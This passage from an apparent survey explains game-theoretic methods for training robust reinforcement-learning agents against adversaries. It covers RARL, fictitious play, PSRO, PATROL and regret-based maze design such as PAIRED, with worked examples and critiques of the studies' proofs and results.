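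The main setting in RARL is the largest force the adversary may use. With a limit of zero, RARL reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning, and as the limit rises, the agent trains on increasingly bad outcomes. With very large forces, learning becomes unstable. Problems can also arise when the adversary learns faster than the agent, which *Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes as a source of overly aggressive disturbances. It addresses this by dividing the penalty accumulated during a run by the total squared size of the disturbances. The adversary then benefits from pushing harder only if the penalty grows faster than the square of the force.

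On the grid with two gaps, preparing for the attacker lowered the return when there was no attack. Pinto and colleagues found no consistent loss of this kind. Without disturbances, their best RARL policy scored 5,444 on the two-legged runner against 5,093 for ordinary training, and 5,854 against 5,418 on a walker. It scored slightly lower on the hopper (3,590 against 3,614) and on a swimming robot (354 against 358). Averaged over 50 training runs per task, RARL scored higher on all four. The grid comparison started from the best possible policy, whereas ordinary training on these tasks often ends with a poor one, which training against an adversary could improve on.

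### Why best responses can chase each other for ever

The two-route game shows what can go wrong when players take turns. Suppose the robot starts on the short route with the camera on the long one, and each player in turn switches to its best response:

| Player that moves | Robot's route | Camera watches | Robot's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | short | long | 4 |
| Opponent | short | short | 14 |
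| Robot | long | short | 6 |
| Opponent | long | long | 16 |
| Robot | short | long | 4 |

After four moves the players are back where they started, and the cycle repeats forever. However long training runs, the robot ends up with a single fixed route, with an exploitability of 4 or 6.

Over a full cycle, the robot uses each route half the time, which happens to be its equilibrium mix. The camera also watches each route half the time, but its equilibrium mix is 60% and 40%. So averaging a cycle of best responses does not reliably produce an equilibrium either.

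RARL limits the number of updates each player makes per turn, so the players need not jump from one extreme to the other, but training can still be unstable. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work that found RARL unstable even on linear quadratic regulation, a basic control problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

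*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves that alternating training can fail even in a simpler setting without navigation. A linear classifier sorts examples into two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, by the sign of a weighted sum of features. Feature $i$ has an average value of $y\mu_i$, and the adversary may shift each feature by up to $\varepsilon$. A feature is non-robust if $|\mu_i| \le \varepsilon$, because the adversary can then cancel or reverse its average.

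If a classifier gives a positive weight to a feature with $\mu = 0.01$, the best response of an adversary with $\varepsilon = 0.02$ is to shift the feature down for class 1, which moves its average there from 0.01 to −0.01. The classifier's best response to the shifted data is a negative weight. The adversary then shifts the feature up, to an average of 0.03, and the classifier returns to a positive weight. Balcan and colleagues proved that the weight on a non-robust feature never keeps the same sign from one round to the next. If there are enough such features, each with $\varepsilon > 2\mu_i$ and bounded variance, and the penalty on large weights is strong enough, the classifier keeps relying on them and its weights never converge.

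The game does have an equilibrium, and the classifier is the same in every equilibrium. At equilibrium, the adversary shifts each non-robust feature by its average, so that the feature's average no longer differs between the classes, and the classifier gives it no weight. Similarly, the camera's 60–40 mix made the two routes equally good. Neither opponent reaches equilibrium by doing the most damage to the other player's latest choice.

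Balcan and colleagues confirmed the effect on artificial data with one robust feature that was right 70% of the time and many weak, non-robust ones. Alternating training produced a classifier with 100% accuracy on clean data, but none of its predictions were secure against the allowed shifts. They also trained a classifier on its worst case by putting the formula for the adversary's best response into the training objective. That classifier was 70% accurate with or without an attack.

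Such a formula exists for linear classifiers but not for neural networks. The proof also assumes that each player finds its exact best response every round, which deep learning rarely achieves. Falling short of the best response may help, however. When Balcan and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones, alternating training did about as well as the direct method if the classifier took a single gradient step per round. With more steps, the classifier responded more fully to the latest adversary and became less robust. Its accuracy under attack fell by 10% with two steps and by almost 20% with three.

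### Answering the opponent's average

In *fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed around 1950, each player responds to the whole record of the opponent's past choices. If the camera has watched the short route in 7 of 10 rounds, the robot chooses its best route against a 70–30 mix. Both players then add their new choices to the record and repeat.

The table shows fictitious play on the two-route game, starting with the robot on the short route and the camera on the long one. Both players choose at the same time, and each breaks ties by picking the short route.

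| Rounds | Robot's share of short-route trips | Camera's share on the short route | Worst-case cost of the robot's average mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 60% | 12.40 |
| 100 | 58% | 60% | 10.64 |
| 1,000 | 48.5% | 60.4% | 10.18 |
| Equilibrium | 50% | 60% | 10.00 |

The averages approach equilibrium, but the individual choices never settle, so the operator has to deploy the average. For example, the robot takes the long route in every round from 919 to 1,007, so an operator who stopped at round 1,000 and kept only the latest choice would get a robot with a worst-case cost of 16.

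Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average strategies in fictitious play converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many choices. The guarantee does not extend to general-sum games. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes Lloyd Shapley's variation on rock-paper-scissors, with three choices per player, in which fictitious play never reaches an equilibrium. Robinson's theorem therefore does not cover games where the other player is a second delivery robot or a driver with its own destination, since these are not zero-sum.

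Her proof also allows very slow convergence. If one player has $m$ choices and the other has $n$, it implies that the gap (the sum of the two players' exploitabilities) shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$ over $t$ rounds. For the two-route game this is $t^{-1/2}$, so halving the gap takes about four times as many rounds. With ten choices each, the bound allows halving to take $2^{18}$, or 262,144, times as many.

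Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play converges at a rate of $t^{-1/2}$ in every zero-sum game. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) disproved this when an adversary decides how the players break ties. Its game is equivalent to one in which a camera watches one of $n$ equally long routes. Later work showed that the $t^{-1/2}$ rate holds for that game if the tie-breaking order is fixed. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) then constructed a game where each player has ten choices and no ties occur after the first round, but the gap to equilibrium shrinks only as $t^{-1/3}$.

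In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) showed that no single polynomial rate holds for all zero-sum games. For every whole number $k \ge 2$, they built a game with $(k+1)^2 - 5$ choices per player in which the gap shrinks as $t^{-1/k}$, again without ties after the first round. With 76 choices, halving the gap takes about 256 times as many rounds. They developed the construction with help from ChatGPT and Gemini, and formalised it in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Nobody has shown that navigation problems behave like these specially built games. Researchers are also looking for faster variants, such as the one in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026), which notes that the gap in a continuous-time version of fictitious play shrinks as $1/T$ over time $T$.

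Each round of fictitious play takes little computation, because it needs one best response per player and no linear program, but the method needs many rounds. In the two-route game, it was still 0.18 away from the solution after 1,000 rounds, while the double-oracle algorithm solved the game exactly in three.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) adapted fictitious play to neural networks. In its method, neural fictitious self-play, each player has two networks. One learns a best response to the opponent through reinforcement learning. The other learns to imitate all the best responses the player has used so far, so it stands in for the player's average strategy. In the version described in *XDO* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2021), a player follows its best-response network in 10% of episodes and its average network in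 the rest. It stores everything it sees to train the first network, and its best-response actions to train the second.

When Heinrich and Silver tested the method on Leduc poker, a small version of the game used in research, it approached a Nash equilibrium while common reinforcement learning methods diverged. Robinson's theorem does not cover the method, because its networks only approximate the best response and the average strategy. The method also requires a finite list of actions, so a designer would have to divide a continuous control such as steering into steps.

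### Keeping a population of opponents

Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, keep old policies instead of compressing them into one average network. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, built the method on the double-oracle algorithm, with trained networks in place of routes and sensor placements:

1. Start with one policy per player that acts at random.
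2. Let every agent policy play every adversary policy in the simulator, and record the average returns in a table.
3. Solve this small game for a mix over each player's policies.
4. Train a new policy for each player by reinforcement learning. At the start of every episode, draw the opponent from its current mix.
5. Add the new policies to the lists, fill in the missing table entries and return to step 3.

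The rule in step 3 need not produce an equilibrium. Lanctot and colleagues showed that other choices of mix turn PSRO into older methods:

| New policy trains against | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| The opponent's latest finished policy | Alternating best responses |
| All the opponent's earlier policies, equally often | Fictitious play |
| The equilibrium mix of the small game | Double oracle |
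| The opponent's policy while it is still learning | Independent reinforcement learning |

In independent reinforcement learning, each player treats the others as part of its surroundings, and Lanctot and colleagues found that the resulting policies can fit their training partners too closely. They saw a milder form of this risk in double oracle, where a policy trained only against an equilibrium mix gets no training in situations that the mix avoids. Their own rules for mixing policies therefore give every policy on the list at least a small probability.

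PSRO inherits the double-oracle guarantee of reaching an equilibrium in a finite two-player zero-sum game if it uses exact best responses, an exact payoff table and the equilibrium mix. When reinforcement learning supplies the responses, the guarantee depends on how well training finds best responses. If neither player's training finds an improvement, the population may be at equilibrium, or training may have missed an improvement.

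PSRO needs a lot of computation, both to train policies and to fill in the payoff table. Training is usually slow, and each new policy may have to relearn basic skills such as walking before it can learn about its opponent. The table also grows quickly. With $K$ policies for each of $n$ players, it has $K^n$ entries, each of which needs repeated simulation. Two players with 20 policies each have 400 pairings, and one more policy each adds 41. Lanctot and colleagues proposed a parallel version that fixes the number of policies in advance, trains them all at once and does without the table. It uses slightly outdated copies of the other policies, so it only approximates PSRO. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) is a more recent attempt to reduce the amount of experience PSRO needs.

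A population can also become impractically large. McAleer and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which one player picks one of two rooms, and both then play rock-paper-scissors there. The second player's policy must specify a move for each room, so there are 9 possible policies. PSRO had to add all 9 in 122 of 150 trials. Ten rooms would give $3^{10}$, or 59,049, policies. The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of situations in which a player has to decide. The lower bounds that Zhang and Sandholm proved for the double-oracle algorithm also apply to PSRO when it uses exact best responses and the equilibrium mix.

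A good approximation can use far fewer strategies than the exact equilibrium. In another of Zhang and Sandholm's games, one player chooses a string of binary digits and the other tries to guess it. In a navigation version, a robot would make ten left-or-right turns while an attacker tries to predict all of them. The exact equilibrium uses all 1,024 routes, but a robot that chooses among just 20 routes with equal probability is caught only 5% of the time, even by an attacker who knows the list.

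McAleer and colleagues' method, XDO, lets a player choose afresh in every situation from all the actions that any policy on its list would take there, whereas a PSRO player draws one policy before the game and follows it to the end. In the game with ten rooms, an XDO player can combine one policy's move in the first room with another's in the second. XDO therefore needs at most as many rounds as there are situations, and in Leduc poker it needed about a tenth as many rounds as PSRO. Each round takes more work, because the small game is now a sequential game instead of a table. The limit on rounds is guaranteed for the version that stores every situation separately, but McAleer and colleagues caution that it may not hold for their neural version.

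Some researchers add several adversaries to RARL without solving a game between them. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) trains a group of adversaries but updates only the few that currently do the most damage. Updating all of them worked surprisingly badly, even when the test opponent was the worst adversary in the agent's own training group. A larger group therefore doesn't help by itself, and results also depend on which opponents the agent meets and how often.

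### Starting with an adversary that makes mistakes

Reddi and colleagues kept a single adversary but made it less precise at first. Their method adds a term for *entropy*, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices:

$$\max_{\pi_1} \min_{\pi_2} \; u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2) + \beta H(\pi_1) - \alpha H(\pi_2).$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are called temperatures. A high $\alpha$ rewards the adversary mainly for acting at random, while $\alpha = 0$ makes it fully rational. In between, it chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(-u/\alpha)$, where $u$ is the agent's return if the adversary takes that action. The adversary is therefore more likely to choose more damaging actions, but it still makes mistakes. Game theorists call the solution a *quantal response equilibrium*.

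In the two-route game, an ordinary opponent moves its camera all at once when the robot's share of short-route trips crosses 50%. An opponent with a positive temperature shifts its probabilities gradually. If the robot itself is fully rational ($\beta = 0$), the solutions are:

| Opponent's temperature $\alpha$ | Robot takes the short route | Worst-case cost against a rational opponent |
|---|---|---|
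| 25 or more | 100% | 14.0 |
| 10 | 70% | 11.6 |
| 2 | 54% | 10.3 |
| 0 | 50% | 10.0 |

At high temperatures, the robot faces an ordinary route-planning problem. A policy for this problem is easy to learn but exploitable. Gradually lowering the temperature leads the robot to the equilibrium.

Reddi and colleagues automate this schedule. They draw the adversary's temperature from a probability distribution and give it to both networks as an input. After each round of training, they move the distribution towards zero, but only as far as they can while keeping the agent's expected return above a chosen threshold. A second limit prevents sudden changes. If the return falls below the threshold, the temperature stays the same or rises.

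The optimal policies for given temperatures provably form a quantal response equilibrium, but the proof does not show that training finds those policies or that the temperature ever reaches zero. If the agent cannot stay above the threshold against an adversary that makes fewer mistakes, training ends with an adversary that still makes some. The method also needs experience at several temperatures in every round, and the designer has to choose a suitable threshold for each task.

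In tests on 15 simulated control tasks, each agent faced a new adversary trained specifically against it. Agents trained with the new method scored 4.2% higher on average than agents trained with no adversary, while RARL agents scored 5.7% lower. In tests that altered masses, friction and similar properties but had no adversary, the gains over the same baseline were 48.7% for the new method and 10.1% for RARL. Both methods are meant to end with the same fully rational adversary, so the difference in scores probably comes from how they get there.

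In a navigation test, a four-legged robot had to cross a small simulated maze while the adversary blew wind across part of it. RARL settled on a poor policy. The agent whose adversary gradually became more rational learned to anchor itself with one leg and push forward with the others, and it reached the goal in wind four times as strong as in training. Reddi and colleagues also tried an adversary that was rational from the start but whose maximum force increased gradually. That agent sometimes reached the goal in the strongest wind too, but across the 15 control tasks this method did 14.7% worse than training with no adversary when tested against a new adversary, and 3.3% worse under altered conditions.

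## Do agents trained this way withstand a new attacker?

An agent that does well against its training adversary may still lose to a new opponent. Researchers test for this by freezing the agent's policy and using reinforcement learning to train a new attacker whose only goal is to beat the agent. Freezing the policy is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually stop changing a model once they have validated it.

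### What the test can show

Suppose training produces an attacker $\hat\pi_2$. The agent's return against $\hat\pi_2$ cannot be lower than its return against the best possible attacker, so

$$v - u_1(\pi_1, \hat\pi_2) \;\le\; \epsilon(\pi_1).$$

The left side is the measured loss relative to the game's value $v$, and the right side is the agent's exploitability. A successful attack shows that the agent's exploitability is at least the measured loss, but a failed attack is little evidence that the agent is robust, because a better attacker may exist.

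In large games nobody knows $v$, so researchers often compare the new attacker with the opponent that trained alongside the agent. At equilibrium, no attacker does better against the agent than this training opponent, so if the new one does, the agent and the training opponent were not at equilibrium.

A weak attacker can even rank agents in the wrong order. In the two-route game, suppose a tester points the camera at each route half the time:

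| | Average cost against the weak attacker | Average cost against the best attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that always takes the short route | 9 | 14 |
| Robot that tosses a coin | 10 | 10 |

The predictable robot looks better when tested against a weak attacker, although it is much easier to exploit. An attacker can be weak because its training was too short, started badly or had too many possible attacks to search.

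### Agents trained by self-play

In self-play, an agent trains against copies or older versions of itself, or of its opponent if the two have different roles. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested agents that other researchers had trained this way for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. The attackers trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as long, and had no access to the internals of the agents' networks.

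The tests were contests between simulated robot bodies, not navigation tasks. The closest to navigation was You Shall Not Pass, a game in which a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The trained attacker won 86% of games as the blocker, compared with 47% for the normal blocker. It never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without touching it.

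Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker's position from the runner by replacing it with a fixed value. The share of games that the blocker won changed as follows:

| | Runner sees the blocker | Runner cannot see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Trained attacker | 86% | 1% or less |

The attacker therefore won by putting its body in positions that the runner observed and handled badly. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone does not explain the attacker's wins.

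The attack's success varied by game and by victim. In sumo between humanoid robots, where an attacker that falls over loses, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it, but the attacker won only 62% and 45% of matches against two other victims, less than normal opponents did. The attack did poorly in sumo between four-legged "ants". Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims are harder to confuse when they observe fewer numbers that the attacker controls (15 for ants, 24 for humanoids), though the two bodies also differ in other ways.

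Retraining the runner against the attacker cut that attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. A second runner, trained against both, still lost 57% of games to the normal blocker, up from 48%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new attacker against each retrained runner, and both new attackers won at least as often as the original had. They won by tripping the runner instead of confusing it. Because the new attackers needed physical contact to win, Gleave and colleagues thought retraining on a larger scale might work.

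### Training against the strongest opponent on a short list

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATROL*, tried repeated retraining for ten rounds on four games, and it failed to settle in any of them. Their own method aims for an equilibrium directly. It trains $K$ agent policies and $K$ opponent policies side by side:

1. For each agent policy, find the opponent on the list that does it the most damage. For each opponent, find the agent policy that does best against it.
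2. Train every policy for a while against the rival found for it.
3. Repeat these steps, then play all the final policies against each other and keep the strongest one for each side.

Unlike population training, PATROL keeps a fixed number of policies, updates them in place and never computes a mix.

Guo and colleagues claim to prove that PATROL converges to an approximate equilibrium and so protects the agent against any attacker. The proof tracks the gap between the highest return that any listed agent gets against the current opponent and the lowest return that the current agent gets against any listed opponent. A gap of zero means equilibrium only if the lists include true best responses. With a single pair of policies, the gap is always zero, however exploitable the policies are. The proof assumes that the number of pairs, $K$, is large enough, but the main experiments used $K = 2$.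 In You Shall Not Pass, adding a second pair raised the win rate against self-play from 33% to 42% in one role and from 81% to 86% in the other. Adding a third pair barely changed the win rates, but this does not show that the two-policy lists contained best responses.

The proof also assumes that the return changes smoothly with the policies, that the learning rate stays within certain bounds and that a neural network estimates the return accurately. One step looks doubtful because the proof establishes an inequality only for the next small update, then applies it to the equilibrium policy. The inequality would hold there if the return were concave in the agent's policy, but Guo and colleagues claim the result for games without this property.

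One of the PATROL paper's test games illustrates the problem. The first player picks $x$ between −50 and 50 to minimise $x^3 - 9x^2 - 2x^3y^2$, and the second picks $y$ from the same range to maximise it. The paper lists $(6, 0)$ as the only equilibrium and reports that PATROL finds it. But when $y = 0$, the payoff is −108 at $x = 6$ and −147,500 at $x = -50$, so the first player would do better by switching to −50, and the point PATROL found is best only among nearby choices.

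PATROL did better than self-play in experiments. Guo and colleagues tested it on the four contests from Gleave and colleagues' study, a simulated game of Pong and the strategy game StarCraft II, none of which is a navigation task. PATROL's policies won 76% and 74% of StarCraft II games against self-play policies, depending on which side they played, but only 52% and 53% in Pong. Guo and colleagues then trained new attackers against each frozen policy in two ways, one of which also rewarded the attacker for disrupting the victim's choices. Both kinds of attacker won less often against PATROL than against three versions of self-play, except in ant sumo, where the results were hard to tell apart.

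The new attackers also won less often against PATROL's policies than the opponents those policies had trained with. Guo and colleagues conclude that the attacks could not produce a stronger opponent. But the best possible attacker would do at least as well as the training partner, because it could copy the partner's policy. The new attackers therefore fell short of the best possible attacker, and the agent's true worst case remains unknown. Even if the proof is correct, it does not guarantee any particular win rate, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. Training with PATROL took 41.5 hours on You Shall Not Pass, compared with 24 for self-play.

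### Letting the attacker learn faster

*Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) keeps the alternating structure of adversarial training but lets the attacker learn much faster than the agent, which is called *timescale separation*. In the simplest version, the attacker finds a best response each time the agent takes one small training step. In a version that needs less computation, both take one training step at a time, but the attacker's steps are much larger.

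The two-route game shows why this can help. When both players switched fully to their best responses, they kept cycling through the same choices. If the robot instead starts by taking the short route 75% of the time and changes that share by only one percentage point after each of the camera's best responses, it moves towards 50% and then stays within one point of it. Its worst-case cost there is at most 10.12. The single-step classifiers that Balcan and colleagues trained had benefited similarly.

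The model also lets the attacker control the other agent only with probability $\lambda$ at each step; otherwise that agent behaves normally. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the attack can change the victim's return by at most $2\lambda/(1-\gamma)^2$. This bound is very loose for long tasks. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it equals $20{,}000\lambda$, while the highest possible return is 100, so it is informative only if $\lambda$ is below 0.5%.

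Liu and colleagues prove that the agent's worst-case return, averaged over the rounds of training, comes within any chosen distance $\delta$ of the best achievable. The proof has several conditions:

- Each policy is a table with a separate probability for every action in every state, not a neural network.
- The guarantee applies to the average over training, so the operator has to draw a policy at random from the training history instead of using the last one.
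- The starting positions must cover the states that the players go on to visit. A robot that always sets out from the same cell fails this condition.

The proof for the version that needs less computation also uses tiny step sizes. Halving $\delta$ shrinks the attacker's steps by a factor of 16 and the agent's by a factor of 256.

The experiments used Kuhn poker, a very small card game, and RoboSumo, a contest between simulated robots. In Kuhn poker, a computer can search the whole game for the best response, so the measured exploitability is exact. Agents trained against exact best responses were the least exploitable, and training with a much faster attacker came close. In RoboSumo, Liu and colleagues had to train new attackers with reinforcement learning. These attackers scored lower against agents trained with timescale separation than against agents trained with equal learning speeds,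 self-play or fictitious play, both when the attacker had full control and when $\lambda$ was 0.7 or 0.3. The poker result is stronger evidence because it does not depend on how well an attacker learned, but the game is far simpler than any navigation problem.

### Disturbances that change gradually

Wind that pushes a robot to the left rarely pushes it equally hard to the right a moment later, yet many adversarial training methods allow such jumps. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, add a second limit. If $p_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, the attacker must satisfy

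$$\|p_t\| \le b \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|p_{t+1} - p_t\| \le c.$$

In most of the experiments, $c$ was a fifth of $b$, so an attacker pushing as hard as possible to the left would need ten steps to push equally hard to the right. The method, GRAD, applies population training to this game, with disturbances to the agent's observations, its actions or both.

The second limit only removes options from the attacker, so the best gradual attack cannot do more damage than the best attack without it. Yet Liang and colleagues found that one existing defence scored higher as they loosened this limit, so the attackers with more freedom must have missed more damaging attacks that were open to them. Liang and colleagues suggest that a smaller set of attacks is easier to search. A standard attack test can therefore overstate an agent's robustness even when the attacker trains from scratch against that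 agent.

GRAD was tested on five simulated bodies that learn to move, from a one-legged hopper to a humanoid, and on no navigation tasks. Liang and colleagues trained new attackers against every agent. They trained each agent with ten random seeds and reported the one with median robustness:

| Disturbance | Type of attack | GRAD's advantage over the strongest alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Gradual | 45% on average |
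| Actions | Standard | 17% on the humanoid |
| Actions | Gradual | 40% on the humanoid |
| Both | Standard | More than 20% on the humanoid |
| Both | Gradual | 10% or more on every body |

The alternatives included agents trained in alternation with a gradual attacker, so GRAD's lead does not come only from having seen this kind of disturbance. When there was no attack, GRAD did about as well as the alternatives. But GRAD trained for 10 to 20 million steps and the alternating methods for 2 to 10 million, so longer training may explain part of its lead under attack.

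GRAD's convergence proof assumes tasks of limited length, a finite list of actions, and best responses within a set tolerance of the true optimum. Under these assumptions, the method must eventually stop, as the double-oracle algorithm does, because it has only finitely many policies to add. The simulated bodies used continuous actions, which the proof does not cover.

### Attacks on simulated navigation and driving

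*Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does cover navigation tasks, but its defence was ordinary adversarial training, with no equilibrium method. A simulated racecar in Safety Gymnasium, a set of test environments with hazards and boundaries, had to reach a goal, follow a circle or press buttons. The attacks made small, deliberate changes to the car's sensor readings. After 10 million steps of normal training, the defended agents trained for another 5 million under one of these attacks.

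The table gives the average rewards, using the lowest result from 15 attack settings for each attacked agent:

| Task | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, worst attack | Defended, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 26.04 | 19.97 | 21.18 |
| Circle | 42.14 | 33.35 | 37.94 |
| Button | 9.15 | 5.38 | 7.51 |

The extra training raised the worst score on all three tasks. Against the attack used in that training, the score rose from 8.45 to 9.29 on Button and barely changed on Goal, but fell from 41.39 to 39.86 on Circle. The defence may have lowered the car's ordinary performance on Circle, but Duan and colleagues did not report the defended agents' scores without an attack. They also did not train a comparison agent normally for the extra 5 million steps, so some of the improvement may come from more practice.

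These attacks are probably weaker than a trained attacker would be. They change the readings one step at a time to alter the agent's choice of action as much as possible, rather than to lower its total reward over many steps. Changing the action does not always hurt the agent, since a navigation task often has several good paths to the goal. The defended scores are upper limits on how well these agents would do against the best attacker.

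An attacker can also come from outside the game that the agent trained on. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained bystanders that take no direct part in the victim's task but affect it through their shared surroundings. In the driving simulator Highway-env, these bystanders cut the victims' success rate by 80% on a highway and 40% at an intersection. Peng and colleagues report that existing defences did not stop the attack. They describe the victims as well trained, but that does not necessarily mean trained to an equilibrium, so the result does not directly test methods such as PATROL. Even an equilibrium between two players, though, would guarantee nothing against a third road user that the model leaves out.

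## Why does a worst-case map designer fail to teach navigation?

An adversary that controls the map can make the agent's task impossible. On the grid with two gaps, it could close both. A program that designs whole mazes can put walls on all four sides of the goal. Minimax training rewards this, because an unsolvable maze lowers the agent's return as far as any maze can.

The agent learns nothing in such a maze, because every action earns the same reward. In some tasks, it learns a bad habit. In *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) built a grid task called Lava World, in which an agent on a small platform searches for a goal it cannot see. The agent loses 1 point per step, and an episode lasts at most 20 steps. Stepping into the surrounding lava ends the episode with a 15-point penalty, even if the goal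 is there. The minimax adversary learned to put the goal in the lava every time. The agent learned to jump in at once, because it would have lost 20 points in a fruitless search. The agent learned the same habit under domain randomisation, since most randomly placed goals also landed in lava.

An earlier maze designer avoided the problem because its makers ruled out impossible mazes by hand. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Design Games*, trained a neural network to place walls one at a time in mazes of 5 by 5 to 8 by 8 cells. The agent had to get from the north-west corner to the south-east corner, and the designer earned more the longer this took. The program rejected any wall that would have blocked the agent completely. Within that limit, the designer found the weaknesses of each agent it faced:

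| Agent | Mazes the designer produced |
|---|---|
| Always takes the shortest path | One long, narrow path without forks |
| Searches each branch to its end before turning back | Wide areas with a single entrance, where the agent visits every cell twice |
| Keeps a wall on its right | Highly symmetric mazes with zigzag walls |
| Learns by deep reinforcement learning, with limited training | Many forks |

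In a second version, each cell blocked the agent only with some probability. The probabilities had to add up to 1, with at most 0.5 on any one cell, so the designer could delay the agent but never stop it. The most damaging choice is to put 0.5 on each of the two cells next to the start, or on each of the two next to the end. The agent then has to pass through one of them, which adds one step on average. The designer found one of these two solutions in a 5-by-5 maze. Zhang and colleagues wanted to generate challenging games and did not test whether agents trained in these mazes became better at navigating others.

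Rules that forbid unsolvable maps require someone to know in advance which maps are solvable. In a small maze, a program can check for a path each time the adversary adds a wall. In the simulated warehouse that Lanier and colleagues describe, an adversary could put items out of reach or keep a vital corridor permanently full of traffic. Writing a rule against every such case becomes impractical as a simulator gains more adjustable parts.

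### Rewarding the designer for regret

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, changed what the designer earns. Their designer maximises the agent's *regret*, which is the gap between the best return achievable in an environment and the return the agent gets there. For a policy $\pi$ on a map $\theta$,

$$\text{Regret}(\pi, \theta) = \max_{\pi'} U^{\theta}(\pi') - U^{\theta}(\pi),$$

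where $U^\theta(\pi)$ is the expected return of $\pi$ on that map.

In these mazes, an agent that reaches the goal at step $M$ out of a maximum of $T$ scores $1 - 0.9M/T$, and one that never reaches it scores 0. Suppose the designer can choose between two maps. On the first, the goal is walled off. On the second, a skilled agent always reaches the goal and scores 0.9, while the agent in training reaches it on only two of nine attempts and averages 0.2.

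| | Skilled agent | Agent in training | Minimax designer earns | Regret designer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walled-off goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable map | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.7 |

The minimax designer picks the map with the walled-off goal, because the agent's occasional success on the solvable map would lower the designer's payoff by 0.2. The regret designer picks the solvable map, where the agent can learn something.

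A *minimax regret* policy is one whose largest regret on any map is as small as possible:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\min_{\pi} \max_{\theta} \text{Regret}(\pi, \theta).$$

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed this rule in 1951 for decisions where nobody can say how likely each outcome is. Dennis and colleagues match the two earlier training methods to older rules for such decisions. Domain randomisation follows Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats all possibilities as equally likely. Minimax training follows Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which ranks choices only by their worst outcomes.

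Minimax regret and the best worst-case return can require quite different behaviour, even when every map is solvable. On the grid with two gaps, where the attacker closes exactly one of them, the best achievable return is 38 with the north gap closed and 42 with the south gap closed. The regrets are:

| | North gap closed | South gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent heads north | 2 | 0 |
| Agent heads south | 0 | 6 |

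The minimax regret agent heads north three times in four. Its regret is 1.5 whichever gap the attacker closes, and no other mix has a smaller maximum regret. In the equilibrium of the original game, the agent heads north only one time in four. The minimax regret agent guarantees an average return of 36.5, compared with 37.5 for the equilibrium strategy, but it does better when the attacker closes the south gap and a high return is possible. If the attacker could also close both gaps, every policy would have zero regret on that map, so the minimax regret mix would stay the same.

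### Three networks instead of two

Nobody can calculate regret directly on a complicated map, because that requires knowing the best possible policy for it. PAIRED, the method that Dennis and colleagues introduced, estimates regret by comparing two learning agents. The name stands for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design. The *protagonist* is the agent that the researchers want to train. The *antagonist* is a second agent of the same design, and the *environment adversary* builds the maps. Training works as follows:

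1. Give all three networks random weights.
2. Let the environment adversary build a map.
3. Let the protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the map several times, without meeting each other.
4. Estimate the regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
5. Update all three networks by reinforcement learning. The environment adversary and the antagonist receive the estimated regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives the same number with its sign reversed.
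6. Return to step 2 with a new map.

Using the antagonist's best attempt in step 4 makes up for some of the antagonist's mistakes. Suppose both agents reach the goal half the time and score 0.9 when they do. An agent that always succeeded would average 0.45 more than either, but comparing the two agents' averages would give a regret of 0. With four attempts, the antagonist succeeds at least once with probability 15/16, and the estimated regret averages 0.39. On a map with a walled-off goal, the estimate is still 0.

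The antagonist cannot affect the protagonist's score on a given map, so it can raise the regret only by raising its own score. Each agent could therefore train on its ordinary score instead, and *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) describes the method this way. Dennis and colleagues tried both and found that ordinary scores led the agents to solve more complex mazes during training, perhaps because regret also depends on the other agent's luck and is noisier. However, the agents they tested on new mazes had trained on regret.

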